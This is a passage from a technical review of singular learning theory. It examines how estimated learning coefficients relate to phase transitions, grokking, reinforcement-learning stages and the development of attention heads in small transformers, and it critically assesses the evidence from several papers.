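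The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training set varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. SGD mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest Bayesian probabilities, and even within this fraction, a function's Bayesian probability correlated strongly with the probability that SGD found it. The result held for several architectures and variants of SGD, on data that included handwritten digits and film reviews. Optimiser and batch size made a smaller but measurable difference. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalize mainly because of the map from weights to functions, not because of a special property of SGD. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) cites further work in which randomly sampled networks that fit the training data often generalize well.

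This is the best evidence that a Bayesian description is informative about ordinary training. But the comparison doesn't use a learning coefficient, so it doesn't test the free energy formula. Mingard and colleagues also mention other work that found larger differences when the Bayesian networks had finite width. The experiment compares only where training ends, so it gives no information about earlier stages.

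Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where some regions are harder to reach than others. They argue that, under reasonable settings, the weights settle into a local version of the posterior with a different temperature and a correction for how accessible each region is. On this account, degeneracy affects where SGD goes, but a region's posterior probability isn't enough to predict whether training will reach it.

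### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

In a Bayesian phase transition, the posterior moves from one region to another as the number of examples, n, grows, as in the calculation with two regions. A dynamical transition occurs within one training run on a fixed dataset. A run on 1,000 examples may use each example thousands of times, but n remains 1,000. The loss stays on a plateau while the weights are near one critical point, where the slope is zero, and then drops as the weights move to another. The two kinds of transition need not coincide.

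Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, looked for both kinds of transition in the same network. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had introduced the model in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the main version that Chen and colleagues analysed, each input is a list of six numbers. One of them, chosen at random, lies between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The network compresses the list to two numbers and tries to reconstruct it:

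f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has two rows and six columns, and b contains six biases, for a total of 18 parameters. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

We can draw the columns of W as six arrows in a plane, one for each feature. When feature i is active, it affects output j in proportion to the dot product of arrows i and j. If the arrows are at least 90° apart, the dot product is zero or negative, and the ReLU removes any negative effect. The network can therefore reproduce four features exactly, using arrows of length 1 that point to the corners of a square. It does not represent the other two features, and each adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss.

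With five or six arrows, neighbouring features interfere. Negative biases can reduce this interference, and longer arrows can compensate for the biases. In the best regular hexagon, the arrows have length 1.32 and the biases are −0.62. An active feature with value 1 then produces 1.13 at its own output and 0.25 at each of its two neighbours' outputs. These errors add less to the loss than ignoring a feature would, so the hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon, which has a lower loss than the square.

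Chen and colleagues proved that the polygons are critical points of the loss and calculated the LLC for three of them. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the hexagon has 17 constrained directions and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, a negative bias switches off the output for the sixth feature. This bias can take any negative value and a short sixth arrow can point anywhere, so three more parameters are free and λ = 14/2 = 7. A variant of the pentagon always outputs the sixth feature's average value, 1/12. This lowers the loss slightly but fixes the three parameters again, so λ returns to 8.5.

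| Solution | Loss | Exact λ | Average λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon with a constant sixth output | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The estimates exceed the exact values by 6% to 17%, roughly one standard deviation across separate chains. Obtaining them required some manual work. Chen and colleagues chose the step size separately for groups of solutions with similar loss, and they discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. Removing these chains may have raised the averages. There are no exact values for the squares with six features. The loss has zero slope there, but its second derivatives are discontinuous, so it isn't analytic.

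### The switch from pentagon to hexagon

The hexagon has the lower loss and the higher λ, so the posterior should switch to it at some number of examples. From the pentagon to the hexagon, the loss falls by 0.02055 and λ rises by 1.5. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, a standard Gaussian that makes large weights less likely. The hexagon's weights are larger, which adds 2.75 to its free energy compared with the pentagon's. The two free energies are equal when

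0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.75

which gives n = 601.

To check this, they sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, which needs no minibatches. For each n they generated ten datasets, ran six chains on each, and classified the samples by the number of corners and positive biases. The dominant solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples. With five features instead of six, it changed from the square to the pentagon, also as predicted. The formula also predicted that a square with one constant output would never dominate in the five-feature model, although it has a lower loss than the plain square, and it never dominated in the samples.

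These experiments test the free energy formula in a nonlinear network at finite sample sizes, and both coefficients are known exactly for the switch to the hexagon. The agreement on the number of examples at that switch is only limited support for the formula, because the prediction depends on constants that are not all known. Without the constant for the prior, the formula would give about 445 examples, and other constants of similar size are unknown. The agreement also requires that the sampler used the loss, which omits a factor of ½ that appears in the printed likelihood. With that factor, the predicted switch would be at about 1,300 examples, twice as many as the samples showed. Below about 400 examples, the comparison fails because many samples don't resemble any known polygon.

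### What training did instead

In the training experiments, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples and minibatches of 20. They started one set of runs near squares with high loss so that the weights would pass through several solutions, but most of these runs made no transition. They started another 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The plateaus in the loss matched the known polygons and their variants. When a run moved from one plateau to the next, the loss dropped and λ̂ rose. λ̂ was negative for the most degenerate squares because the sampling chains escaped to solutions with lower loss.

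No training run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although this was the clearest Bayesian transition and most of the posterior is already at the hexagon at 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest the move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. A Bayesian transition therefore need not have a counterpart in training, at least over the 4,500 to 5,000 passes through the data that they allowed.

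They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that whenever training moves between two solutions, the posterior also switches between them at some number of examples. For the move from a square with one constant output to the pentagon, the formula predicts the switch at about 380 examples, or 327 if the constant for the prior is left out. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for most of the moves they observed but is inconclusive for two between highly degenerate squares. Most of these calculations use estimated coefficients, and several predict a switch at so few examples that the formula may not hold.

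The hypothesis does not determine whether the posterior favours the new solution at the n used for training. Some runs moved from the plain pentagon to the one with a constant output. At 1,000 examples, this lowers n·L by 6.9 but raises λ·log n by 10.4, so by this formula the posterior favours the plain pentagon by about 30 to 1. SGD left it anyway because it follows the slope of the loss, with no penalty for a higher λ. By the same formula, the posterior favours the new solution only above about 1,600 examples.

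The Bayesian and dynamical transitions therefore involve many of the same solutions and mostly go from simple to complex, but they occur under different conditions. The shared trend toward complexity could also be explained without a Bayesian posterior. Earlier research on linear networks predicts the same trend by describing gradient descent as moving between saddle points with successively lower losses, as the network learns one direction in the data after another.

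### Grokking

Some networks fit their training set early, perform badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly generalize. This delayed generalization is called grokking. The usual example is addition modulo a prime p, where the sum starts again from zero when it reaches p, so with p = 53, 50 + 10 gives 7. The network is trained on some of the p² possible pairs and tested on the rest.

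Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob estimated learning coefficients for this task in a 2023 hackathon project. Lakkapragada reports that they found λ̂ grew linearly with p in networks that had generalized, whereas the number of pairs in the full addition table grows as p². One would expect this if the networks had learned a common procedure rather than a separate answer for each pair, although the estimates don't identify the procedure.

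Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tracked λ̂ during grokking. Their network has one hidden layer whose units square their input. Their main experiment used p = 53, 1,024 hidden units and 100 random starting points. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimate of λ then rose to a peak and fell while accuracy on new pairs increased sharply. The estimates used only training data, but they contained information about generalization that training accuracy didn't.

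In grokking, the estimate λ̂ falls, whereas it rose in the superposition model. Free energy is consistent with both results. In the superposition model, the loss fell by enough to outweigh the increase in complexity. In grokking, the memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training data, so the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy once n is large enough. The theory is therefore hard to refute with training curves alone, since λ̂ can rise if the loss falls, and can fall if the loss doesn't rise much. The theory also doesn't explain why generalization is delayed. Cullen and colleagues stress that the dataset is fixed, so grokking is not a Bayesian transition in n, and that the time of the jump depends on how SGD moves between the solutions.

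Cullen and colleagues also compared λ̂ with the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The two curves were similar until the network had generalized, so λ̂ added little information about the jump itself beyond the trace, an older measure. Afterwards, λ̂ continued to fall to a plateau while the trace rose. This can happen under the formula for quadratic losses, because once a direction is steep enough to count fully, making it steeper increases the trace but not λ̂. The network may therefore have been losing constrained directions while the remaining ones became steeper, which is how they interpret the result.

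Their theoretical predictions are less convincing than the measurements. With K hidden units, each unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, and one of these 3p directions is redundant because the weights can be rescaled. This gives a generic coefficient for the generalizing solution of

λ = ½·K·(3p − 1)

The final estimates did grow linearly with both p and K. For the memorizing solution, assuming that the incoming weights stay at their random starting values and only the outgoing weights learn gives a λ between ½·p·(2p − 1) and ½·pK.

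For the network with p = 53 and K = 1,024, these formulas give a coefficient of 80,896 for the generalizing solution and between about 2,780 and 27,100 for the memorizing one, which reverses the claimed order. Cullen and colleagues call the formula for the generalizing solution a reference value and say that a trained network may use fewer distinct units. The network would have to use fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 for its coefficient to fall below the upper limit for memorization. The two coefficients also belong to different models, because one calculation freezes the incoming weights and the other lets them vary.

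The generic formula can't be exact for this task. The network has 53 outputs for each of 2,809 possible pairs, or 148,877 in total, but the formula counts 161,792 constrained directions, so some of these directions leave every output unchanged. The claim that grokking moves from a higher to a lower λ is based on the measured curves.

Lakkapragada mentions a side experiment with the opposite result. In a regression on sine waves, a wide ReLU network meant to memorize had a lower λ̂ than a compact model built from sine functions and meant to generalize. A lower coefficient therefore doesn't identify the generalizing solution when the architectures differ.

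### Predicting when a transition will happen

Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to grok. He adapted the Arrhenius law from chemistry, in which the waiting time for a reaction grows exponentially with the energy barrier the molecules have to cross. In his version, the logarithm of the time between memorizing and generalizing depends linearly on the free energy difference between the two states.

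He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the pairs, and 168 of them grokked. A straight line fitted to these 168 runs sloped downwards, as he expected, but it explained little of the variation in times. It is also unclear which sign to expect, because his printed equation, taken literally, predicts an upward slope.

The weak result has several possible causes. If the training loss is about the same before and after the jump, the free energy difference is mostly the change in λ̂ multiplied by log n. With 1,124 training pairs, log n is about 7, so an error of 10 in λ̂ would change the free energy difference by about 70. The fit also leaves out the 332 runs that never grokked. Some of them may have needed more time, so the longest waiting times are probably underrepresented. A more basic problem with the analogy is that the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier,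 not on the difference between the initial and final states. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work.

He repeated the test on 60 toy models of superposition, where one run can contain several transitions. He smoothed the loss curve and counted a stretch as a transition if it contributed at least 10% of the total fall in loss. This time the fitted line sloped upwards. A simpler method of finding transitions, without smoothing, gave a downward slope from the same experiment, and he considers the result inconclusive. Free energy differences can't currently be used to predict when a network will change.

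### From loss to regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards its actions receive rather than from correct answers. It adjusts its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to this case. It replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward and the current policy's expected reward, and it treats each trajectory, one complete episode of the agent's actions and their consequences, as an example.

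The posterior favours policies with low regret in the same way that it previously favoured weights with low loss. The trajectories may come from earlier versions of the policy, so each one receives a weight that corrects for how likely the policy under consideration would be to produce it. With G_n for the estimated regret, Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy near a suitable local minimum w₀ is

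F_n = n·G_n(w₀) + λ·log n + smaller terms

The proof requires that no possible trajectory earns more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the model can represent an optimal policy. A random environment can violate the condition, because a lucky episode may earn more than the best policy does on average. Multiplying every reward by ten also makes regret ten times as important relative to λ, without changing the agent's task.

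They trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid of 13 × 13 cells, whose outer cells are walls. Reaching the cheese earns a reward that shrinks with each step. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random location in the other 60%. The environment has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

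Training went through three stages. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was, so it eventually reached the corner but wasted moves by bumping into walls. Next it took a shortest path to the corner, choosing one through the cheese if possible. Finally, it went directly to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, the average λ̂ was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The spread was large in the last two stages, with standard deviations of 47 and 85. At the transitions between stages, the regret fell abruptly and λ̂ rose.

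In the last stage λ̂ gradually declined in every run, although the policy hardly changed. As with the late fall after grokking, the weights were changing in a way that wasn't visible in the network's behaviour.

Someone who stopped training at the middle stage might think that the mouse had learned to find cheese, when it had learned to go to the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Elliott and colleagues argue that the free energy formula gives one reason for it, because the posterior can favour a simpler policy with higher regret until n is large enough. If the two policies differed by 0.01 in regret and by 203 in λ, as the averages for the last two stages do, then according to the formula the posterior would switch to the more complex policy at about 250,000 trajectories.

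They didn't test such a number. They predicted only that regret would fall in steps and λ̂ would rise at each step, because the relation between the posterior and SGD is as unsettled here as it is in supervised learning. They also chose the settings for the 25 runs to get as many runs with two transitions as possible. The three stages are common in this environment, but with other settings the mouse sometimes or always skipped the middle one.

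### The limits of small experiments

Direct comparison with a posterior is possible only in very small models. The superposition network has only 18 parameters, but the sampler of Chen and colleagues already failed at 4,000 examples. Most chains started near the pentagon with a constant output and rarely left, although the hexagon has the same λ and a lower loss. In this respect the sampler behaved like SGD. For a network with millions of weights, researchers can observe training and estimate λ near a checkpoint, but they can't check whether the whole posterior has moved to a new solution.

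Small experiments can still refute general claims. The posterior moves from pentagon to hexagon but training did not, so training does not always make the transitions that the posterior makes. Confirming a general claim is harder, because many of these experiments used starting points or settings that made transitions easy to see. The predictions about which polygon dominates the posterior are stronger evidence than curves that rise and fall together, because the predictions also included a solution that would never dominate. Nobody has a list of a language model's possible solutions from which to make such predictions, so the evidence there has to come from matching changes in λ̂ with structure that other methods can find.

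## Following the coefficient through training

To follow a language model through training, researchers estimate λ̂ at many checkpoints and plot the estimates against training time. They mark where the curve levels off or turns, then use other measurements to find out what the network learned between marks.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied this design to two small transformers. Their language model has about 3.4 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, without the feedforward layers found in ordinary transformers. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile. Their regression model has 51,717 parameters and two complete transformer layers, and learns to solve small linear regression problems.

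To find the boundaries between stages, they smooth the curve of estimates and calculate its slope against the logarithm of the step number. They place a boundary wherever the slope is zero. If the curve flattens without changing direction, they place a boundary where the slope is closest to zero, provided it is within a chosen tolerance. The result depends on the smoothing, the tolerance and the spacing of the checkpoints, but once these are fixed, a program places the boundaries without further judgement. The idea comes from Bayesian phase transitions, in which the posterior stays concentrated near one solution before moving to another.

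Every sampling chain started with the same random seed, so chains at different checkpoints used the same minibatches and the same noise. This makes the curve smoother by reducing chance differences between checkpoints. For the language model, nβ was about 22. The standard choice of β = 1/log n would make nβ about 324,000 for the five million training examples, but would require very small steps and long chains. Hoogland and colleagues give the localization strength γ as 100 in one place and 200 in another. By the formula for quadratic losses, a direction then needs a curvature of about 5 or 9, respectively, to contribute half its full value to λ̂, so the estimate mostly reflects the more sharply curved directions. Even with these settings, estimating λ̂ at all the checkpoints took about 200 GPU hours, compared with six for training the model.

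### Five stages in a small language model

| Stage | Training steps | Change in λ̂ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Rises | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises | Token positions and common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Attention to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Continuing sequences that occurred earlier in the text |
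| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Mostly stops rising | No significant change found |

At about step 900, the model's predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. Their cross-entropy was only 0.3 above the minimum for a model that sees just the current token. Until then, removing positional information barely changed the loss. During LM2 this information became important, and the model improved sharply on common sequences of three and four tokens.

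During LM3 and LM4 the model formed an induction circuit, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had described in 2022. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "urs" records that "D" came before it. When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer attends to that position and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. The circuit works even for names that did not appear in the training data.

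Hoogland and colleagues measured both kinds of head on sequences of random tokens, where memorized phrases don't help. Two heads in the first layer attended increasingly to the previous token during LM3 and LM4, and two heads in the second layer began to find earlier matches during LM4. The model also improved at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. They measured this as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

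The evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. LM2 covers a sevenfold increase in the number of steps, so many developments in the middle of training would fall within it by chance. The boundary at step 900 is more informative because two measured changes occur close to it. The induction circuit has no clear starting point, because its heads began to use each other's outputs during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of the circuit.

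Nobody has explained why λ̂ fell during LM3, though Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible. They found stages LM1 to LM4 in all five training runs with different random seeds, although LM5 split into further stages in three of them. But Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trained three more models in the same way and report that the fall was absent in some runs. Each of these models still developed at least one previous-token head and one induction head, so the fall isn't necessary for the circuit to form.

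A one-layer language model shows a different mismatch. It also reached its best fit to the pair frequencies and began to use token positions at step 900, but this was its second boundary. The first came at step 400, when its λ̂ began a fall that lasted until step 900. Hoogland and colleagues didn't investigate why λ̂ fell.

### Falling complexity in a regression model

Each sequence in the regression problem has a hidden rule t, a list of four random numbers. The model receives up to eight examples, each an input x with the output y = t·x plus noise, and predicts each output from the examples before it. Since t is new for every sequence, the model has to infer it from the examples in that sequence.

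This model's training has five stages, LR1 to LR5. In LR1, the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict values close to zero, which is the best prediction if it ignores the examples, because the rules average to zero. In LR2, up to step 40,000, it learned to use the examples. λ̂ then fell throughout LR3 and LR4, until step 320,000. Meanwhile, predictions continued to improve on typical sequences but became worse on inputs much larger than those common in training. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in LR5. The stages were very similar across all five random seeds.

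Many weights in the model's final layer normalization shrank to almost zero during LR3 and LR4. Layer normalization rescales the activity inside a network and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If this weight and its bias are both zero, the coordinate is always zero, and the later weights that multiply it can take any value without changing the output. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall in λ̂. They used no penalty on large weights in this model, so the training process or the architecture must have caused the shrinkage.

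They point out that the argument strictly applies only to weights of exactly zero. If the weights are merely very small, the exact LLC can stay the same while λ̂ falls, because the sampler barely detects the directions that have become almost flat. The timing doesn't fully match either, since the token embeddings, which convert inputs into internal activity, began to lose a dimension in the second half of LR2, when λ̂ was still rising, though more slowly.

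The free energy formula favours a lower λ at equal loss. But Hoogland and colleagues note that an ideal Bayesian posterior wouldn't have concentrated on the more complex solution if a simpler one had the same loss. The fall in λ may therefore result from a difference between gradient training and Bayesian inference, and they consider a full explanation an open problem.

They also compared λ̂ with the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which showed only one of the four boundaries. This comparison favours λ̂ because the boundaries come from the λ̂ curve. The first two boundaries are also clearly visible in the loss curve, so only the last two would have been hard to find without λ̂.

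### A solution that appears and later gives way

In some transformers, a solution that works on new problems appears during training and is later replaced by one that works only on familiar problems. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied such a case using a similar regression problem. The models had about 2.65 million parameters, and each sequence contained up to 16 examples. The researchers drew M rules in advance and trained only on these, rather than drawing a new rule for every sequence. They trained separate models for values of M from 1 to 32,768, and one with an unlimited supply of rules.

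There are two natural ways to estimate the rule. Ridge regression ignores the list of M rules and calculates

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

where X and Y contain the earlier inputs and outputs, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise. It works equally well on new rules, and it is the best method when the supply of rules is unlimited. A specialized method instead gives each of the M known rules a weight proportional to exp(−E/(2σ²)), where E is the sum of that rule's squared errors on the earlier examples, and then takes the weighted average of the rules. For any finite M, this method has the lowest possible loss on the training rules, but it fails on new ones. As M grows, the gap between the two methods shrinks.

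Models with M up to 128 ended close to the specialized method, and those with M of at least 362 ended close to ridge regression. When M was between 16 and 128 rules, the loss on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again, because the models learned a general method and then lost it.

Carroll and colleagues also compared the models' behaviour on the training problem. They recorded every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences and used principal component analysis to find the combinations of predictions that varied most. The second component largely separated ridge regression from the specialized method, although the analysis had included neither method. Models with intermediate M moved towards ridge regression along this component before they turned towards the specialized method. The first two components accounted for only 27.5% of the variation,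 so they leave out most of the differences between checkpoints.

They explain the detour by the competition between loss and complexity in the free energy formula. If the specialized solution has a lower loss but a higher λ, the posterior favours ridge regression when n is small and the specialized solution when n is large. A larger M delays the switch because it narrows the gap in loss and should make the specialized solution more complex. In the earlier example with coefficients of 20 and 70, halving the gap in loss and doubling the gap in λ would move the switch from about 54,500 to 248,000 examples. With very few rules, the specialized solution should have both the lower loss and the lower λ, so there is no reason for a detour.

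The measurements support part of this account. Among the models that ended near the specialized method, λ̂ increased with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where the detour begins, but it stopped rising above M = 32. Carroll and colleagues didn't expect this and suggest that the models may not have learned the specialized method completely. If λ itself levels off for the specialized solution, the longer delays at larger M must come from the shrinking gap in loss.

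All their estimates of λ are for fully trained models. The value for ridge regression comes from models with a large M that ended training at that solution, not from models that passed through it on the way to another. A network near ridge regression may have a different λ when there are only 32 rules, because λ depends on the data distribution as well as the weights.

The theory also predicts that models should eventually leave ridge regression for every finite M, but models with 362 rules or more never did. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible explanations, including limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to learn, and a real difference between gradient training and Bayesian inference, but they don't settle on one. The superposition model also stayed at the pentagon when most of the posterior was at the hexagon. The free energy account therefore suggests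 why a simple solution might come first, but we can't yet use it to predict whether or when training will leave that solution.

### Refined coefficients

A single LLC for the whole network doesn't show where a change occurred, so Wang and colleagues introduced refined LLCs. For an attention head, they hold all the other weights at their trained values and consider only the settings of the head's weights near the trained ones that raise the loss by less than ε. The volume of these settings shrinks as a power of ε, and the exponent is the head's weight-refined LLC. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen dataset, such as computer code, instead of the loss on the training distribution. One can also combine the two refinements.

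The definition of the learning coefficient requires the starting point to be at a minimum of the loss. Data-refined estimates can fail this requirement, because weights that minimise the loss on mixed text don't usually minimise it on code alone.

Refined LLCs don't add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the model y = abx with a true product of 6, freezing b at 3 leaves a loss that is quadratic in a, so the refined LLC for a is 1/2. The same is true for b when a is frozen at 2. These sum to 1, but the whole model's LLC is 1/2, because changes in a and b can compensate for each other only if both are free.

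### Telling attention heads apart by their curves

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the 16 heads of the language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. They first classified the heads without using λ̂. They replaced each head's output with its average value, found the 1,000 predictions that worsened most across 100,000 text samples, and checked which kind of pattern these predictions involved. They supplemented automatic classification with inspection by hand.

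Two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token and one attends to the current token, and two heads in the second layer are induction heads. The other eleven are multigram heads, which mostly help predict common sequences of tokens. The tokens of a multigram need not be adjacent, as in "prevent … from" or an opening bracket and its closing bracket.

The heads' refined curves were similar at the start of training and then separated. Automatic clustering of the second layer's curves consistently put the two induction heads in one group and the six multigram heads in another. Among these multigram heads, those that had memorized more sequences tended to end with a higher estimate. The induction heads and a head that matches brackets had lower estimates, which fits the idea that a simple rule needs less information than a long list of phrases.

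Two of the eight heads chosen at random would have a 1 in 28 chance of being the induction heads, so the separation is unlikely to be luck, but the test is small. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by looking at the curves, and they found the usual measures of clustering quality unhelpful with only eight curves per layer. Clusters from the first model also mostly identified the right heads in three other models, which is a better test. The exceptions were in the first layer, where the method confused a previous-token head with a current-token head in one model and failed to separate the current-token head in another.

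With data refinement, the two induction heads had almost the same estimate on general text at the end of training, but head 1:6 had a much higher estimate than head 1:7 on code (layers and heads are numbered from zero). Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 had specialized in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head separately, the predictions that depended most on 1:6 did contain more punctuation and special characters.

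The code curves also suggested that head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before head 1:6. Wang and colleagues checked this by ablating one induction head at a time and measuring when the remaining head improved in-context learning, and they found the same order. This is better evidence than a similarity between two curves for the whole network, because ablation confirmed a difference between particular heads that λ̂ had suggested.

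However, ablation scores and refined LLCs partly measure the same thing. Ablation changes a head's output, while the sampler changes its weights, and both measure how much the loss rises. A head that matters a great deal to the predictions may score highly on both for this reason alone. Wang and colleagues describe the LLC as a kind of ablation, and they found that ablation scores separated many of the same heads with less computation. The refined curves separated 1:6 and the current-token head more clearly, while ablation showed more clearly that one multigram head, 0:0, behaved unusually in early training.

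### How the multigram circuit was found

A single attention head can complete a simple pattern, but nested brackets may require heads in different layers to work together. Wang and colleagues suspected heads began working together this way around LM3, when the two-layer model started to behave differently from a one-layer model. If so, some heads might have lost what they had learned about simple patterns.

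To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the target distribution for a data-refined LLC. A one-layer model can't predict patterns that need two layers, so the estimate should mainly reflect simpler ones. Early in training, each head's estimate was similar to its estimate on ordinary text, but the two diverged around LM3. By the end of training, the relative decline was especially large in the multigram heads of the first layer. This was unexpected because ablation had shown that these heads were involved in predicting multigrams throughout training.

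Wang and colleagues proposed that the first-layer heads had stopped completing simple patterns themselves and begun to supply information to second-layer heads. They looked at which predictions depended on each head at different points in training. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, it helped match brackets instead. The ability to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" moved from head 0:0 in the first layer to head 1:0 in the second.

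The most direct test used head 1:5, which specializes in matching brackets. Ablating it sharply increased the loss on artificial sentences with parentheses. To find out whether it relied on the first layer, Wang and colleagues used a method called path patching:

1. Run the model with the first-layer multigram heads ablated, and save the output of head 1:5.
2. Run the model again with every head intact.
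3. Replace the output of head 1:5 in this second run with the saved output, and measure the loss.

This removes only the information that reaches the predictions through head 1:5, so the first-layer heads' other effects remain. With nested brackets, the loss began to rise at the stage when Wang and colleagues had predicted the heads would change roles. With unnested brackets, the effect was small by the end of training. During LM4, a measure of how strongly later heads read from earlier ones also increased between the two groups of multigram heads.

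The refined LLC suggested where to look for the circuit, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the ablations and this measure of the weights. The path-patching result covers only one head and one kind of pattern in one trained model, so it supports a circuit for nested brackets more strongly than the broader claim that multigram heads in the two layers cooperate on complex patterns.

### Learning rate, batch size and momentum in ResNet18

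λ̂ can also be compared between training runs with different settings. In their experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one.

One would hope to see this association with a measure of complexity, but it doesn't show that a lower λ̂ causes better generalization, because the settings change many things besides λ̂. In one set of runs with momentum, Lau and colleagues used seven batch sizes from 16 to 1,024 and trained every network for 100,000 steps. With 50,000 training images, the network with the smallest batches was trained on each image 32 times, and the one with the largest batches 2,048 times. Differences in λ̂ or accuracy between them could therefore come from the number of passes as well as the batch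 size.

The size of the weights is another possible common factor. ResNet18 uses batch normalization, which rescales the activity after most layers. Doubling the weights of such a layer leaves the network's output essentially unchanged, but a random movement of fixed size then has half the effect. The curvature in those directions falls to a quarter, and λ̂ falls with it, although the exact LLC is the same. Large or noisy steps tend to make these weights grow, because the gradient is at right angles to them. Higher learning rates and smaller batches might therefore lower λ̂ without making the solution more degenerate. Lau and colleagues also tried an explicit penalty on large weights, at strengths from 0 to 0.1, but this changes the size of the weights directly, so it can't show whether λ̂ changes because of weight size or degeneracy. Comparing weight sizes between runs would show how serious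 the problem is.

The association also doesn't show that λ̂ is a useful predictor, because someone who knows the learning rate could already rank these networks without sampling anything. To be useful, λ̂ would have to predict differences between networks trained with the same settings, or rank networks trained with settings that weren't used to find the association. The theorems don't show that it can do either, because they concern a Bayesian posterior.

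### What can go wrong when reading stages from curves

When λ̂ changes direction at about the time a circuit forms, the circuit may have caused the change, or both may have a common cause. A network's loss, weights and curvature all change together as it learns, and a change in curvature alone can make λ̂ change direction.

Hoogland and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence. They acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal connection, and they don't claim that the same stages occur in other transformers. The regression model provides some evidence that curvature doesn't explain everything, because λ̂ and the Hessian trace sometimes moved in opposite directions. The language model's results are less clear. Its Hessian trace reflected the boundaries at the end of LM1 and LM3, but not the one at the end of LM2, and it kept rising after LM4. Wang and colleagues also note that the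 trace is computed from second derivatives at one point, and λ̂ from first derivatives at many nearby points. Agreement between the two therefore makes a numerical mistake less likely. It doesn't show that λ̂ measures the LLC, because λ̂ is roughly proportional to the trace when most of the curvature lies in directions that the localization term dominates.

Some of the changes in behaviour and structure that Hoogland and colleagues found near their boundaries may be coincidental, because they looked for them after placing the boundaries, and with enough measurements some will change near any boundary. Their automatic procedure and repeated runs reduce this risk but don't remove it. The boundaries also moved when Wang and colleagues calculated λ̂ on other collections of text. For some collections, the fall in LM3 ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500, and for others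 it flattened out. They think the most likely reason is that nβ had increased from 23 to 30, not that the texts differed. If so, a modest change to the sampler can shift a boundary by 1,000 steps or hide a stage.

No true LLC values are available for these transformers, so nobody can say how far off the estimates are. Wang and colleagues concede this but believe the estimates still rank the heads correctly. The LLC is also defined at a minimum, and many checkpoints are not at one. Hoogland and colleagues answer that a sufficiently strong localization term gives stable estimates throughout training, and they speculate that λ̂ may describe a different landscape in which the current weights are at a critical point. But the localization term pulls towards the trained weights, and a strong enough pull makes almost any estimate stable, whether or not it is correct.

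An intervention would be better evidence than another matching curve. One could train the same language model on text with few repeated sequences, so that an induction circuit would be of little use, and fix the sampler's settings and the rule for placing stage boundaries beforehand. If LM4 reflects the formation of induction heads, the rise in λ̂ during that stage should shrink or disappear along with the heads.

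## Free energy derivatives and changes to the training data

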